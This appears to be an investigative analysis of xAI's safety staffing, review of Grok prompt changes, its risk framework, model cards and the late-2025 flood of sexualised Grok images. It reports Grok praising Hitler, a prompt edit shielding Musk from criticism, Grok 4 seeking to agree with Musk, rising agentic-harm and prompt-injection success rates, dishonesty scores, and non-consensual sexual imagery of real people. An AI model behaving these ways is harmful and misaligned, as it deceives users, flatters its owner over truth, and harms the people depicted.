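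| The Post's former employees | No | Dates not given | Training data, image and audio work at xAI; some worked at X | Unknown | Musk's push for more users, and managers who ignored warnings |
| Devin Kim | Yes | September 2025 | Research tools, then about two months on the AI safety team | Plaintiff; heads a safety nonprofit | Ba |

Kim's account is surprisingly kind to Musk for a lawsuit against Musk's company, as Bellan also remarked. The complaint states that Musk expected xAI to follow the law and carry out appropriate safety testing, and that Ba defied him. Kim may believe this, since he met Musk three days before he was dismissed and came away thinking that Musk was on his side. It is also convenient for the lawsuit, because a manager who was disobeying the owner would have had a strong motive to get rid of the person pointing it out.

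The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different kinds of safety. Kim worried mostly about weapons and racial bias, while Field's second source was talking about an unruly chatbot and Musk's dislike of censorship. Musk could have wanted Grok to swear and mock people and also wanted xAI to test whether it would help with anthrax weapons. Kim's complaint gives some support to this reading. It describes Musk's stated goal as making xAI's models reject anything he perceived as "woke", and it attributes Grok's praise of Hitler to clumsy instructions meant to correct the model's supposed bias.

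Blaming Ba does not clear Musk either, because Ba led safety as well as research. If Kim is right, Ba thought safety was useless, and Musk knew by 12 September 2025 that Ba could not name one of the company's own tests. Ba still stayed for another five months.

Kim's story also complicates the second source's remark that people survived at xAI by "shutting up". Kim spoke up and still did well for most of a year. xAI promoted him, let him join the safety team and gave him time with Musk before he lost his job. Colleagues who saw this could easily have concluded that silence was safer, whatever Ba's real reason was.

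Kim contradicts the second source's claim that there was "zero safety whatsoever" at xAI, at least for the summer of 2025. Kim says the company then had an AI safety team, an outside adviser and a project testing Grok for bias. He has no firsthand knowledge of what came next. The complaint alleges that most of the safety team left after his dismissal, but for that he relied on what former colleagues told him or announced in public.

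## Did xAI still have a safety team?

xAI's safety team was already tiny when Kim joined it in July 2025. Siddiqui and colleagues reported two or three members for most of that year, and Kim's own figure, three of 200 technical employees, comes to 1.5 per cent. A few departures could have emptied a team of that size, so the first source's claim that xAI had let it go is less extraordinary than it sounds.

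The two figures may not cover the same people. The Post's figure covers the team responsible for preventing major harms, such as someone using Grok to build a cyberweapon. Kim's covers people who worked on safety training. His figure is also undated, and the company grew several times over while he was there. If Kim counted himself, his dismissal in September 2025 reduced the group by a third.

Norman Mu, who led the small safety team, credited it in his farewell post on X with xAI's first official risk management framework (a written policy on the dangers of its models), first model cards and first rounds of safety training.

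### The departures of December 2025

Mu, Vincent Stark and Alex Chen all announced in early December that they were leaving. Stark's title was head of product safety, which normally means preventing harm from features that users see, such as image editing. Gold says all three worked on the safety team, but Chen worked on Grok's personality and behaviour, which was only partly a safety job because it also involved deciding how funny or rude the chatbot should be.

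The team had lost its best-known leaders but may still have had members. Gold reported that several people had left, but not that everyone had. In early February, Siddiqui and colleagues wrote that xAI was trying to recruit "more people to the AI safety team", which suggests that some kind of team still existed. Kim's complaint alleges that most of the team left after his dismissal. If it had only two or three members before those departures, at most one remained, though Kim's lawyers may have been using a wider definition of the team.

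After Ba left in February 2026, nobody publicly known to have led safety work at xAI still worked there. However, if Kim is right that Ba had contempt for safety, Ba's departure may not have harmed that work.

Immediately after quoting the "dead org" remark, Field pointed out that Musk's new organisation chart had no safety team. The chart is weak confirmation of the remark because it divided the company by product, so a few safety specialists working inside Imagine or the main Grok group would not have appeared on it. It also went out of date quickly. *Elon Musk admits xAI ‘wasn’t built right’ as only 2 co-founders remain* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported in mid-March that Musk was rebuilding the company from the ground up. Still, xAI had just been through a worldwide scandal over its image generator, so it had good reason to show any substantial safety team it had.

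Musk could have corrected the story when he replied to it publicly, but he argued that separate safety teams have no real power. That would be an odd defence if xAI still had one. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, thezvi concluded that "what used to be the safety team has left". That is a reasonable reading of the reply, but Musk did not give a headcount, and given his view of safety teams, he might not have mentioned a small one.

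### Dismissed or resigned?

xAI dismissed Kim, whatever its reason. Stark, Mu and Chen announced their own departures, and Gold places the announcements around the time of a meeting at which Musk "was really unhappy" about restrictions on Imagine. That timing would fit people who resigned after losing an argument, but it would equally fit people whom Musk had pushed out. Ba's farewell was warm. He thanked Musk and promised to stay close "as a friend of the team", according to Fortune (2026).

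The clearest case of safety layoffs concerns X. Gold cites a report in The Information that in November 2025 X laid off half of an engineering team that worked partly on trust and safety, social media's usual term for work against abuse and illegal content. xAI already owned X by then. An xAI employee who said a few months later that the safety team had been "let go" could have meant those layoffs, or could have confused them with the December departures. Field's paraphrase is too short to rule out either possibility.

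So "let go" fits Kim and the engineers at X, but nobody has shown that it fits the three leaders. There may also have been dismissals in January or February that never became public. The first source worked at xAI into 2026 and could have known about them.

Whether xAI dismissed its safety staff or they resigned matters for judging the company's intentions. Dismissing the whole team would mean that xAI had decided to do without one. If the staff resigned, xAI may have wanted a safety team but made the job unbearable. The result for users was much the same either way, because xAI made no visible effort to replace these people until after the image scandal.

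### Hiring after the scandal

That effort included adverts for several new posts. Siddiqui and colleagues found one for a manager to deal with law enforcement and another for a technical specialist to build models that detect abuse, spam and threats to children. Their article appeared about ten days before Field's, so xAI was trying to hire safety staff around the time the first source called safety a "dead org". The adverts are consistent with that claim, since a company with a full safety team has less need to advertise.

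xAI was still looking in June. xAI's *Member of Technical Staff* (2026), posted on the first of that month, is an advert for a product safety engineer on the Imagine team, with a base salary of $180,000 to $440,000. The engineer would build real-time moderation for images, video and audio, measure risks such as deepfakes, and respond when something went wrong. The advert asks for all this to be done while "preserving creativity and user freedom". At that salary the post was probably a serious one. But the listed duties do not include stopping a release, and an advert proves only that a company wants to fill a job. Nobody appears to have been publicly named as the successor to Stark or Mu.

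SpaceX's investor documents do little to show whether xAI still had a safety team. Bloomberg's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* quotes a passage in which SpaceX acknowledges continuing "changes in personnel" and "organizational restructurings" as it absorbs the businesses it has bought, but this wording could refer to a safety team or any other department. Bloomberg also describes a letter that raises an accounting question rather than a safety one, arguing that the staff departures might oblige SpaceX to check whether xAI had lost value.

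Castillo Madrid's apparent mention of a safety team at the New York hearing in October 2026 is weak evidence that xAI had rebuilt one. The Riverdale Press took its account from a council news release, which quoted her only as saying "could look into that specific instance". The words "her safety team" are the release's paraphrase. Even if she used them, a team that looks into a complaint might consist of moderators who deal with posts on X, and need not include anyone who tests models before release.

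Calibre800's *NY CONSIDERA ‘INACEPTABLES’ LAS EXPLICACIONES DE SPACEX SOBRE LOS RIESGOS* (2026), which carries a report by the Spanish news agency EFE, quotes Menin as saying that the company's claim to focus on safety was not credible, because Grok had produced a sexualised image of her in seconds. Her demonstration is good evidence of a weak safeguard, but a company with safety staff can still have weak safeguards.

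A month later the company laid off around 60 people who had worked on Imagine, most of the team, according to The Information's *Elon Musk’s AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team*. xAI had wanted to place its new safety engineer in that group, and if it had filled the post it advertised in June, the engineer may have been among those laid off. Safety specialists inside a product team can influence the work early, but they can lose their jobs when the product falls out of favour, even if its features remain available to users.

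### Why the headcounts are hard to compare

The size of xAI's safety team depends heavily on which jobs are counted as safety work. xAI's *Manager, Safety Operations*, an undated advert for a job in Bastrop, Texas, describes a team of analysts who act on violations of the rules on X and Grok, process appeals, and label examples to train Grok to enforce the rules. The advert says the manager will help by "minimizing existential risks", but most of the listed work is content moderation, done in shifts that cover the weekend. Including these analysts would give a much larger safety team than the Post counted, but would not add anyone who tests models for dangerous abilities.

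X's own safety staff are also a separate group. Sources at X and xAI told Gold that these staff had little or no oversight of what Grok posted. The human data team doesn't belong in the count either, although its members shape how Grok answers. Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026) describes hundreds of experts who train Grok in subjects from finance to science. Some of them no doubt mark harmful answers as bad, but their main job is to make Grok more useful.

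The Post's figure changed as others repeated it. WIRED's *Former OpenAI Staffers Warn That xAI’s Poor Safety Record Could Complicate SpaceX’s IPO* covers a May 2026 letter to investors, written in part by Guidelight AI Standards, a watchdog founded by two former OpenAI employees. According to WIRED, the letter cites the Post as saying that xAI had "two or three" people working on safety as of January. The Post had given that number for most of 2025, and only for the AI safety team, which did not include the product safety staff or the moderators. By January, after the December departures, the team may well have been smaller.

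The Post contrasts xAI's two or three people with "dozens" on similar teams at OpenAI and other rivals. The contrast is probably fair in broad terms, but the rivals' dozens may include people who train models to refuse requests or do AI safety research, and at xAI those people might have worked on other teams. OpenAI is also a much larger company, so the share of technical staff would be a better measure. Kim's 1.5 per cent is the only such share available for xAI, and there is no equivalent for its rivals.

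The share of staff working on safety can also mislead, because much safety work does not shrink with the company. Finding out whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon takes about as much effort at a firm with 200 engineers as at one with 2,000. xAI was also releasing models to tens of millions of users, and it meant those models to match those of its largest competitors. Two or three people could write a safety framework and run some standard tests, but however good they were, they could hardly have checked every model, image feature and companion character that xAI released in 2025.

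### Four things "dead" could mean

When the first source called safety "a dead org", he might have meant that it had no staff, no authority, no working procedure or no output. Whether he was right depends on which he meant and on the period in question.

| Meaning | Most of 2025 | December 2025 to February 2026 | March to December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No staff | False: there was a very small team | Possible: the known leaders had gone, and no public count of the rest exists | Probably false by October, but without names or numbers |
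| No authority | Largely true: managers often ignored warnings | Probably true | Unknown |
| No procedure | False on paper: there was a written framework | Alleged by both of Field's sources | Partly false: xAI agreed to more government testing |
| No output | False: there were model cards and safety training | Unclear | Depends on what the company published with each model |

The claim that safety staff had no authority has the best support, and most of the evidence for it dates from when xAI still had safety staff. That evidence includes the ignored warnings from X's safety staff and Ba's alleged contempt for safety work. But if Kim is right about Grok Code 1, Musk stepped in to stop Ba, so safety concerns could prevail if they reached Musk and he agreed with them. That gave the staff some influence, but not the power to stop a release themselves.

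"No staff" is a fair exaggeration for the weeks just before Field's article, if it refers to AI safety specialists and not to moderators. It is not accurate for xAI's whole history, and it is less accurate for the rest of 2026. The letter to investors, which was highly critical of xAI, acknowledged that the company had expanded an agreement with the White House to allow tests of its models before release. Somebody at xAI presumably has to arrange those tests, though not necessarily a safety team.

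### Did losing the team turn Grok towards sexual content?

The spring 2025 waiver shows that Grok's turn towards NSFW content began before the December departures, and other evidence supports this. In a note, human resources told the human data team to ask job candidates whether they would be comfortable with explicit material. Weeks after Musk returned to the company full time, xAI released Ani, a flirtatious companion character instructed to be "always a little horny". In June, a post on X about Grok's willingness to undress or edit photographs of real women drew more than 27 million views.

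Kim testified to the council that the company considered "tasteful nudes" acceptable, according to Calibre800. He had left the company by mid-September 2025, so if he was speaking from his own experience, it held that view at least two and a half months before Stark, Mu and Chen announced their exits.

The focus on NSFW content may have caused some of the safety staff's departures, rather than resulted from them. The first source said that many colleagues disliked that focus.

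A narrower version of his claim is more plausible. In December, xAI built its image-editing tools into X, which let anyone with an account alter a picture, and the flood of sexualised images began late that month. The three leaders had announced their exits a few weeks earlier. An experienced head of product safety might have delayed that release or insisted that the tools refuse to undress real people.

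Grok had reportedly been complying with most requests to undress people since the spring, even though xAI still had its safety team then. Unless Stark or Mu objected to the December release and had some chance of being heard, their absence probably mattered less than how little power xAI had given its safety staff.

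## Were changes to Grok checked before release?

xAI's safety staff had little power to stop a release, but a company can also check changes through ordinary engineering review. The second source said that xAI didn't do this: engineers put changes straight into the public version, and for a long time no human reviewed them. xAI's own explanation of a failure in February 2025 confirms the charge for one kind of change, edits to Grok's system prompt. The charge fits new models less well, because xAI did test those, although it sometimes published the results only after the public was already using the model.

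### How a release review works

Suppose an engineer wants to add a line to Grok's system prompt. At a company with a working review process, she submits the line as a proposal, and the software records who wrote it, when and why. Without that record, the company may be unable to find out later who made a harmful change.

Next, a program runs several hundred fixed questions through the chatbot, first with the old prompt and then with the new one, and flags answers that have got worse. The questions should include provocations and requests that Grok ought to refuse, because a prompt line meant to affect one topic can change answers on many others. If the tests are missing or too narrow, users asking ordinary questions find the fault soon after release.

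A second person then reads the proposal and the test results, and approves or rejects the change. This catches mistakes that are obvious from reading them. When approval is only a custom, people who are new, in a hurry or determined to avoid the review will skip it, unless the software blocks any change that lacks a second approval.

Even an approved change should go first to a small share of users, perhaps one in a hundred, while staff watch the output and roll back to the earlier version if they see a problem. A fault that reaches everybody at once suggests that the company skipped this stage. If staff are slow to notice a fault or to roll back the change, users get bad answers for hours.

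A new model needs all this, plus the slower tests for dangerous abilities. A company could therefore review its models carefully but barely review its prompt edits.

### February 2025: one employee, no second approval

In February 2025, users noticed that Grok's system prompt told it to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Igor Babuschkin, the co-founder who then led engineering at xAI, confirmed this on X. According to *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025), he said that an employee had changed the prompt "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". He said the employee had come from OpenAI and had not "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet", and that Musk was not involved.

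This is very close to what the second source described a year later, and it comes from a named co-founder who had no reason to make his company look careless. One employee could change the instructions behind everyone's Grok without anyone else's approval. xAI may have had a rule against doing so, but nothing enforced it. A colleague would hardly have needed test results to object to a line that shielded the company's owner from criticism by name. The employee being new to xAI's culture doesn't help the company's case, since reviews exist partly to catch newcomers' mistakes.

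Nolan writes that Grok censored its answers "briefly" but does not say for how long. According to Babuschkin, xAI removed the line as soon as people pointed it out. He did not promise a new check and thought that "the system is working as it should", because xAI let outsiders read its prompts. Outsiders did find the fault this way, but they can only read a prompt once it is live, so their scrutiny cannot replace a review before release.

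### May 2025: a promise of review

On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on X. It also wrote that it was sceptical that six million Jews had died in the Holocaust. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" of the prompt and said that whoever made it had bypassed the company's existing review of prompt changes. The change seems to have been live for about a day at most.

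If that account is right, xAI had some kind of review by May, at least on paper, ending the "long time" without one. But one person could still bypass it, a weakness xAI had not fixed in the three months since February.

This time xAI promised to add checks so that nobody could modify Grok's prompts without review, according to a letter to Musk on a U.S. Senate (2025) website, signed by sixteen members of Congress from both parties. xAI also said it would publish the prompts and have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

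### July 2025: the antisemitic posts

On 4 July, Musk announced that xAI had significantly "improved" Grok. Over the following days, Grok praised Hitler, endorsed violence against Jews and, according to the U.S. Senate letter, repeated one neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times in an hour. xAI apologised and traced the posts to a change in the code that passes instructions to Grok on X. The change had made Grok echo the posts it was answering, including extremist ones. xAI said the change was live for 16 hours.

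xAI did not blame a rogue employee for this. If the change was authorised, the missing check was probably testing, since a handful of provocative posts might have been enough to reveal the problem. The monitoring was poor too. Sixteen hours is a long time to leave up a fault that at its worst produced the same slur about every 36 seconds, and the company had promised constant monitoring only two months earlier.

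More faults appeared after xAI launched its next model, Grok 4, that same week. *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025) describes two that xAI acknowledged. When users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the web and found a meme in which Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". When they asked what it thought about a topic, it looked up what Musk or xAI had said and tried to agree. In response, xAI changed the prompts again and published the new wording. "What is your surname?" is an ordinary question, so xAI's tests before release must have been narrow or its staff must have overlooked the answers.

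### Did the promises hold?

The July posts don't prove that xAI broke its May promise, which was about unreviewed changes. A reviewer may have approved the July change without good tests. The U.S. Senate letter asked Musk to explain by 11 August 2025 which checks xAI had added since May, what tests it ran before updates, and whether it had followed the same process in both months. A full answer would be better evidence on the second source's claim than anything xAI has said about a single incident.

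xAI kept its promise to publish the prompts only loosely. It shared the July fixes promptly. But in late August it apparently added instructions against misuse to the prompt and published them only later, according to an update to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong. For a while, outsiders could not read the version in use, and outside readers were the safeguard that Babuschkin had relied on in February.

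Three incidents cannot show how often unreviewed changes went live. If xAI's staff edited Grok's prompts 300 times in 2025 (an invented figure), three serious failures would be 1 per cent of the total, and the other 297 edits might have been carefully reviewed or might have been harmless by luck. Users notice only the changes with conspicuous effects. But the February incident did reveal what xAI's system allowed. If one new employee could publish an edit alone, many of his colleagues could too.

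### The Risk Management Framework

xAI's main written procedure is its Risk Management Framework, which it later renamed the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework. The earliest draft from xAI (2025) has the date 10 February 2025, so the company was writing about risk management in the very month that an employee changed the prompt on his own. The framework deals mainly with catastrophic misuse and with "loss of control", meaning an AI system that people can no longer direct or shut down.

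| Version | Numerical limits | Who is responsible | Check before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts, February 2025 | Examples only, such as 15 per cent on a virology test | A "risk owner" each for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control | xAI "intends" to run the listed tests |
| August 2025 | Grok answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted biology and chemistry questions, and lies on fewer than 1 in 2 questions in a test of honesty | Risk owners, without names or areas | The two limits, though benefits may outweigh a risk |
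| December 2025 | The same two | Risk owners, who also carry out audits and watch for incidents | A review of test results and safeguards |
| June 2026 | None | Risk owners, with legal and compliance reviews | Evaluation is a condition of public release |

In a second draft, dated 20 February, xAI (2025) said that the framework would apply only to models not yet in development, and that it would publish an updated version within three months. xAI (2025) published the finished framework after six months, on 20 August. It was firmer in one respect, because it replaced the example figures with two actual limits.

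In other respects the wording became weaker. Under the February draft, safeguards were adequate "only if" Grok's results stayed within the stated thresholds, while under the August version the need for safeguards "may depend" on results. The draft committed xAI to "immediately notify" the police or other agencies of an imminent catastrophe, but under the August version it "may" notify them if it decides this is warranted. The August version also dropped the three areas for which the draft had proposed risk owners. It is unclear from the August version who, if anyone, could stop a release.

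The two limits are also poor tests of whether a model is safe to release. The honesty limit uses MASK, a benchmark that compares a model's answers under pressure to lie with what it says it believes when asked separately. A model that lied 49 per cent of the time would pass. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, another version of the LessWrong post, objects that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims of its own at great cost to people. That seems right, because a model could be truthful in MASK's scenarios and dangerous in others.

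The limit on restricted questions is more sensible. xAI wrote the questions with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the limit concerns help that a would-be attacker might want. But *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* points out that xAI did not say in August whether Grok met the limit. The Grok 4 model card, issued the same day, reports a refusal rate on a different set of requests, which show clear intent to commit a crime.

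When Field's article appeared, xAI was using the version of its framework that it had finished on 30 December (xAI, 2025), after the three safety leaders had announced their departures. This version adds "pre-deployment reviews" of test results and safeguards, makes the risk owners responsible for periodic audits, and allows employees to report breaches anonymously. It conflicts with the second source's account only if xAI carried out the reviews and he was talking about models from that period. The framework shows that the procedure exists on paper, but xAI would have to produce a dated approval for a particular release to show that staff followed it.

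None of the versions describes a review for edits to the system prompt. This is a large gap, because xAI uses the prompt as a safeguard. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) reports that putting the company's refusal policy in the prompt greatly reduced the number of harmful requests that Grok answered, and that including a warning about jailbreaks (tricks to get round refusals) also helped. Someone who edits the prompt can therefore weaken Grok's defences without changing the model.

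xAI also counts Grok's presence on X as a way of evaluating it in the real world, since staff can watch what it posts and respond quickly. Monitoring after release is worth having. But it means that the public meets a fault before xAI's staff do, as happened in July.

### Grok 4 and its late model card

Musk unveiled Grok 4 late on 9 July 2025, according to Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025). xAI published no model card with it, although the company had agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to be open about its models' abilities and risks. Nolan quotes Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at xAI's competitor Anthropic, who called the omission "reckless". xAI published the card on 20 August, six weeks after the launch.

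In the meantime, some people concluded that xAI had not tested Grok 4 for dangerous abilities. Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser, denied this on X. He wrote that the company had run "dangerous capability evals", or tests, but he gave no results. Hendrycks had an interest in defending xAI's record, but he was also in a position to know, and colleagues could have contradicted him if he had made it up. So xAI very probably did run such tests, though until the card appeared it was fair to complain that nobody outside the company could judge them.

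The card does not show whether xAI finished the tests before the launch. Its results cover the versions available to customers in August, and xAI could have run or repeated some of the tests after 9 July. Nolan reported Hendrycks's post on 17 July, so the post could have appeared up to about a week after the launch. Kim says he proposed stronger tests for biological risk that same month, which would fit with xAI already having some tests that did not satisfy its own staff.

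The results were serious enough to justify a report on launch day. With its safeguards removed, Grok 4 scored between 60 and 71 per cent on a test of practical virology, depending on the version, against 22 per cent for human experts. xAI called biology its "area of highest concern" and put filters on biological and chemical weapons topics in all its products. The February draft had suggested 15 per cent as an example limit for this test. xAI never adopted that limit and may have meant it for a model with safeguards on, so Grok 4 didn't breach it. Still, the only limit xAI kept unchanged from the draft was the example for MASK, 50 per cent, and Grok 4 stayed below it at 43.

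The card also includes no test for antisemitism or other hate speech, even though it came out six weeks after Grok praised Hitler. It does include a test of political bias, which checks whether Grok frames one side of an argument more kindly than the other.

xAI was quicker with its next two cards. It dated xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) 19 September and xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) 17 November, the days on which it released those models. For both it reused the refusal test from Grok 4, which makes the results easier to compare but also means that a weakness in the test would carry over from one model to the next.

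### What xAI measured in the 2026 models

| Model | Available to users | Date of card | Harmful chat requests answered | Dishonesty on MASK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | About 0% | 43% |
| Grok 4.20 | Before 7 April 2026 | 7 April 2026 | About 0% | 27% |
| Grok 4.5 | 8 July 2026 | 14 July 2026 | 1.1% | 0.67%, with new grading |
| Grok 4.6 | 12 August 2026 in the EU | 12 August 2026, revised 17 August | 0.93% | 1.9%, with new grading |

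Most of the apparent improvement in the MASK figures after Grok 4.20 may come from the new grading, which no longer counts a false statement as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role. From Grok 4.5 onwards, xAI also described its harmful requests differently and included some with well-hidden intent, so the small rise in the fourth column doesn't prove that Grok became less safe.

xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) is the most revealing of these documents, because it was the first after Field's article and it contains bad news. On AgentHarm, which asks a model to carry out malicious tasks such as fraud using software tools, Grok 4.20 went along with 30 per cent, against 14 per cent for Grok 4. On AgentDojo, which hides hostile instructions in the material that a model is working on, attackers succeeded 33 per cent of the time. The figure for Grok 4 had been 2 per cent. The card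 compares the two models on honesty, biology and hacking but leaves Grok 4 out of the table with these results, so a reader has to find the old card to notice the decline. The test conditions may have differed, since xAI had used a protective system prompt for Grok 4 and does not make clear whether it did so again. Even so, a rise from 2 to 33 per cent needed an explanation, and the card has none.

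A reviewer who went strictly by the framework would have had no reason to hold Grok 4.20 back. The framework set numerical limits for restricted questions and MASK, but none for malicious tasks or hidden instructions. Grok 4.20 met the MASK limit easily. For restricted questions, where the limit was 1 in 20, xAI gave no figure and wrote only that its filter refused "almost all" direct requests. The company concluded that the model did not pose significantly more risk than earlier ones. Microsoft's *Grok 4.20 Reasoning*, a page for its cloud customers, rated the model less safe than others Microsoft had evaluated.

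The card also reports that when xAI's testers gave Grok 4.20 a system prompt that encouraged misuse, the model cooperated in 32 per cent of cases, twice the rate for Grok 4. xAI attributed this to the model's greater obedience to its system prompt. This bears on the prompt edits of 2025, because obedience that is useful with a good prompt also makes an unreviewed edit more dangerous.

xAI did let outsiders test an early version of Grok 4.20, both for its refusals and for deceptive behaviour. It neither names them nor gives their findings. But their involvement, along with several thousand test prompts in six languages, is hard to square with "zero safety whatsoever", even if the phrase was closer to the truth when the second source worked there.

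Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the next model, Grok 4.5, went on sale on 8 July 2026. Its model card followed six days later. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) states that its main purpose is to describe what the model can do, and about half of it covers coding, office work and research. The safety results are mostly good. With all safeguards on, Grok 4.5 refused 97.9 per cent of dangerous biology requests and 96.7 per cent of dangerous chemistry requests. If those requests resemble the restricted questions in the old framework, the model would have met the framework's limit of 1 in 20, but xAI had dropped that limit two weeks earlier.

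SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) states that Grok 4.6 scored below the safety thresholds for dangerous knowledge, citing the framework of 30 June. In that framework, xAI (2026) mentions thresholds and "risk tiers" but gives no numbers for them, though it may well have numbers in an internal version. Outsiders can check that Grok 4.6 scored 67.4 per cent on the virology test, but not whether that score is below the threshold.

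Within five days, xAI had corrected four sets of results in the Grok 4.6 card, including those for self-harm and dishonesty. To its credit, it listed the corrections openly, though the errors suggest that it had prepared the card in a hurry. Standard jailbreaks worked less often on Grok 4.6 than on Grok 4.5 (0.04 per cent of the time, compared with 0.73), but the failure rate on StrongREJECT, a public set of jailbreaks, rose from 1.5 to 3.9 per cent.

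In September, SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) promised the company's "best-calibrated safeguards to date". A launch announcement is weak evidence for that, and xAI's *Trust & Safety* page commits the company to a detailed card for every frontier model. Even a good card is limited evidence of review before release, because it describes one version of a model at one time and doesn't cover later changes to the prompt. The 2026 cards also cover models that produce text. The Grok 4.20 card mentions that the chatbot can use Imagine to make pictures, but reports no tests of the pictures.

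### What the law requires

For most of 2025, xAI's safety documents were largely voluntary. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, lists xAI among twelve companies that had published such a policy by December. Two sets of rules have since made much of this documentation a legal requirement.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Large developers must publish a framework for catastrophic risks, follow it and review it every year. By the time they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report that describes its intended uses and restrictions and summarizes their risk assessments and any role outside evaluators played. They must report critical safety incidents to the state.

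Two days before the Act took effect, xAI replaced the definition of a catastrophe in its framework with the Act's. This lowered the threshold from more than 100 deaths to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Both definitions also count damage of over $1 billion. In the same document, xAI declared that its framework complied with the Act. The Act was not yet in force, so this was the company's own opinion and not a regulator's finding.

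If the 2026 cards were the reports that the Act requires, they were late. The Grok 4.20 card lists languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions, much as the Act requires, but xAI wrote it after the model was already public. The Grok 4.5 card came six days after that model's launch. xAI may have published the required information somewhere else in time, or it may argue that an early version of Grok 4.20 was only a trial. Any enforcement would be up to California's attorney general.

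The EU's AI Act requires makers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and publish a summary of their training data. Makers of the most capable models must also evaluate them, reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents. xAI published the required training-data summary promptly for Grok 4.6. SpaceXAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) also covers Grok 4.6 and is dated the day Grok 4.6 was released in the EU. The lawsuit's allegation that Ba misdescribed Grok Code 1 to avoid European testing remains unproven.

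xAI has signed the safety part of a voluntary EU code of practice, which sets out how companies can meet the safety duties. It took much of the vocabulary of its June 2026 framework from this code. Under the code, a developer sends its framework and a report on each model to the European Commission's AI Office, but need not publish either in full. The thresholds missing from the public text may therefore be in a version that European officials can read.

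## What the sexualised-image episode shows about the safeguards

xAI's 2026 model cards report no tests of the pictures that Grok makes, so the best evidence about its image safeguards is what happened after xAI built image editing into X in December 2025. Within days, users were having Grok undress real women and children in public view, and xAI took about two weeks to block this on X. The second source had said that there was "zero safety whatsoever" in the image model as well as the chatbot. Taken literally that was wrong, but the safeguards that did exist stopped very little of this abuse.

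### From launch to block

X users got the editing feature on 29 December, according to The Independent. Anyone with an account could have Grok alter a photograph of a real person, with or without that person's consent, and Grok posted the result publicly instead of letting the user decide whether to share it. David Thiel, a former chief technology officer of the Stanford Internet Observatory, told Siddiqui and colleagues that Grok was "completely unlike" any other image-editing service.

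Grok posted far more images after 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. In the New York Times investigation *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images from that day to 8 January, against 311,762 in the nine days before. Musk's post probably helped to start the rush, but the feature was only two days old, so some of the increase would have come anyway.

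On 8 January (9 January according to The Independent), X restricted making images with Grok on the platform to paying users. The number of images fell a great deal, but critics said X was simply charging for abuse. They had a point, since a paywall reduces the number of people who can misuse a feature without changing what the feature will do.

X blocked the content itself on 14 January, but reports disagree about how far the block reached. Siddiqui and colleagues describe a ban that applied only where images of real people in revealing clothes are illegal. Conger and colleagues quote X as saying that nobody could now ask Grok's account for such images. According to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, from the AI education company DeepLearning.AI, X blocked edits of real people's photographs worldwide but blocked newly generated pictures of real people only where the law forbids them, which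 could reconcile the two accounts.

The block seems to have worked fairly well on X. A week later, Grok's account was ignoring most requests to put women in bikinis, although it still produced some tamer images of that kind. But Grok's own app and website still let users make sexual content in private. xAI had promised the same legal limits for the app, but Siddiqui and colleagues found that American users could still make revealing images of real people there. Knobloch, in *Media report*, notes that The Verge found Grok would still undress men in images, which suggests that xAI had built the fix around the complaints it was getting, which were mostly about women and children.

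Later evidence is patchier. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), published in October, cites Reuters for findings that Grok still made sexualised images of people even when users said the subjects had not consented. The findings apparently come from a test by Reuters, not from Ofcom, the British communications regulator whose investigation the article covers. The article does not say when the test took place.

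The sexualised image that Menin made of herself at the New York hearing in October 2026 shows that Grok's safeguards still had a gap nine months after the block. A single image does not show how often Grok still met such requests. BKReader does not say whether Menin used X or the separate app, where the limits had always been looser. At the same hearing, British member of Parliament Jess Asato testified about her legal dispute with the company over explicit images and videos that Grok had allegedly made of her.

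### How many images?

The best-known count comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), the campaign group behind the estimate of 3 million. It drew a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images Grok produced on X between 29 December and 8 January. CCDH classed 12,995 of the sampled images as sexualised, and 101 of those appeared to show children. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the results.

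Each sampled image stood for about 231 images on X, which gives an estimated 3,002,712 sexualised images over eleven days, including 23,338 that appeared to show children. On average, Grok made about 190 sexualised images a minute, and one that appeared to show a child about every 41 seconds. The rate must have been higher after 31 December than in the two days before.

If the sample was random, sampling error barely affects the larger figure, which has a 95 per cent range of about 2.97 to 3.03 million. The estimate for children is based on only 101 images, so its range is proportionally much wider, from roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

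Errors in sorting the images could matter more. CCDH used AI to help with the analysis, and guessing someone's age from a picture is hard. If CCDH mistook one in every thousand sexualised adults for a child (a hypothetical rate), those errors would account for 13 of the 101 images, or about 3,000 of the 23,000.

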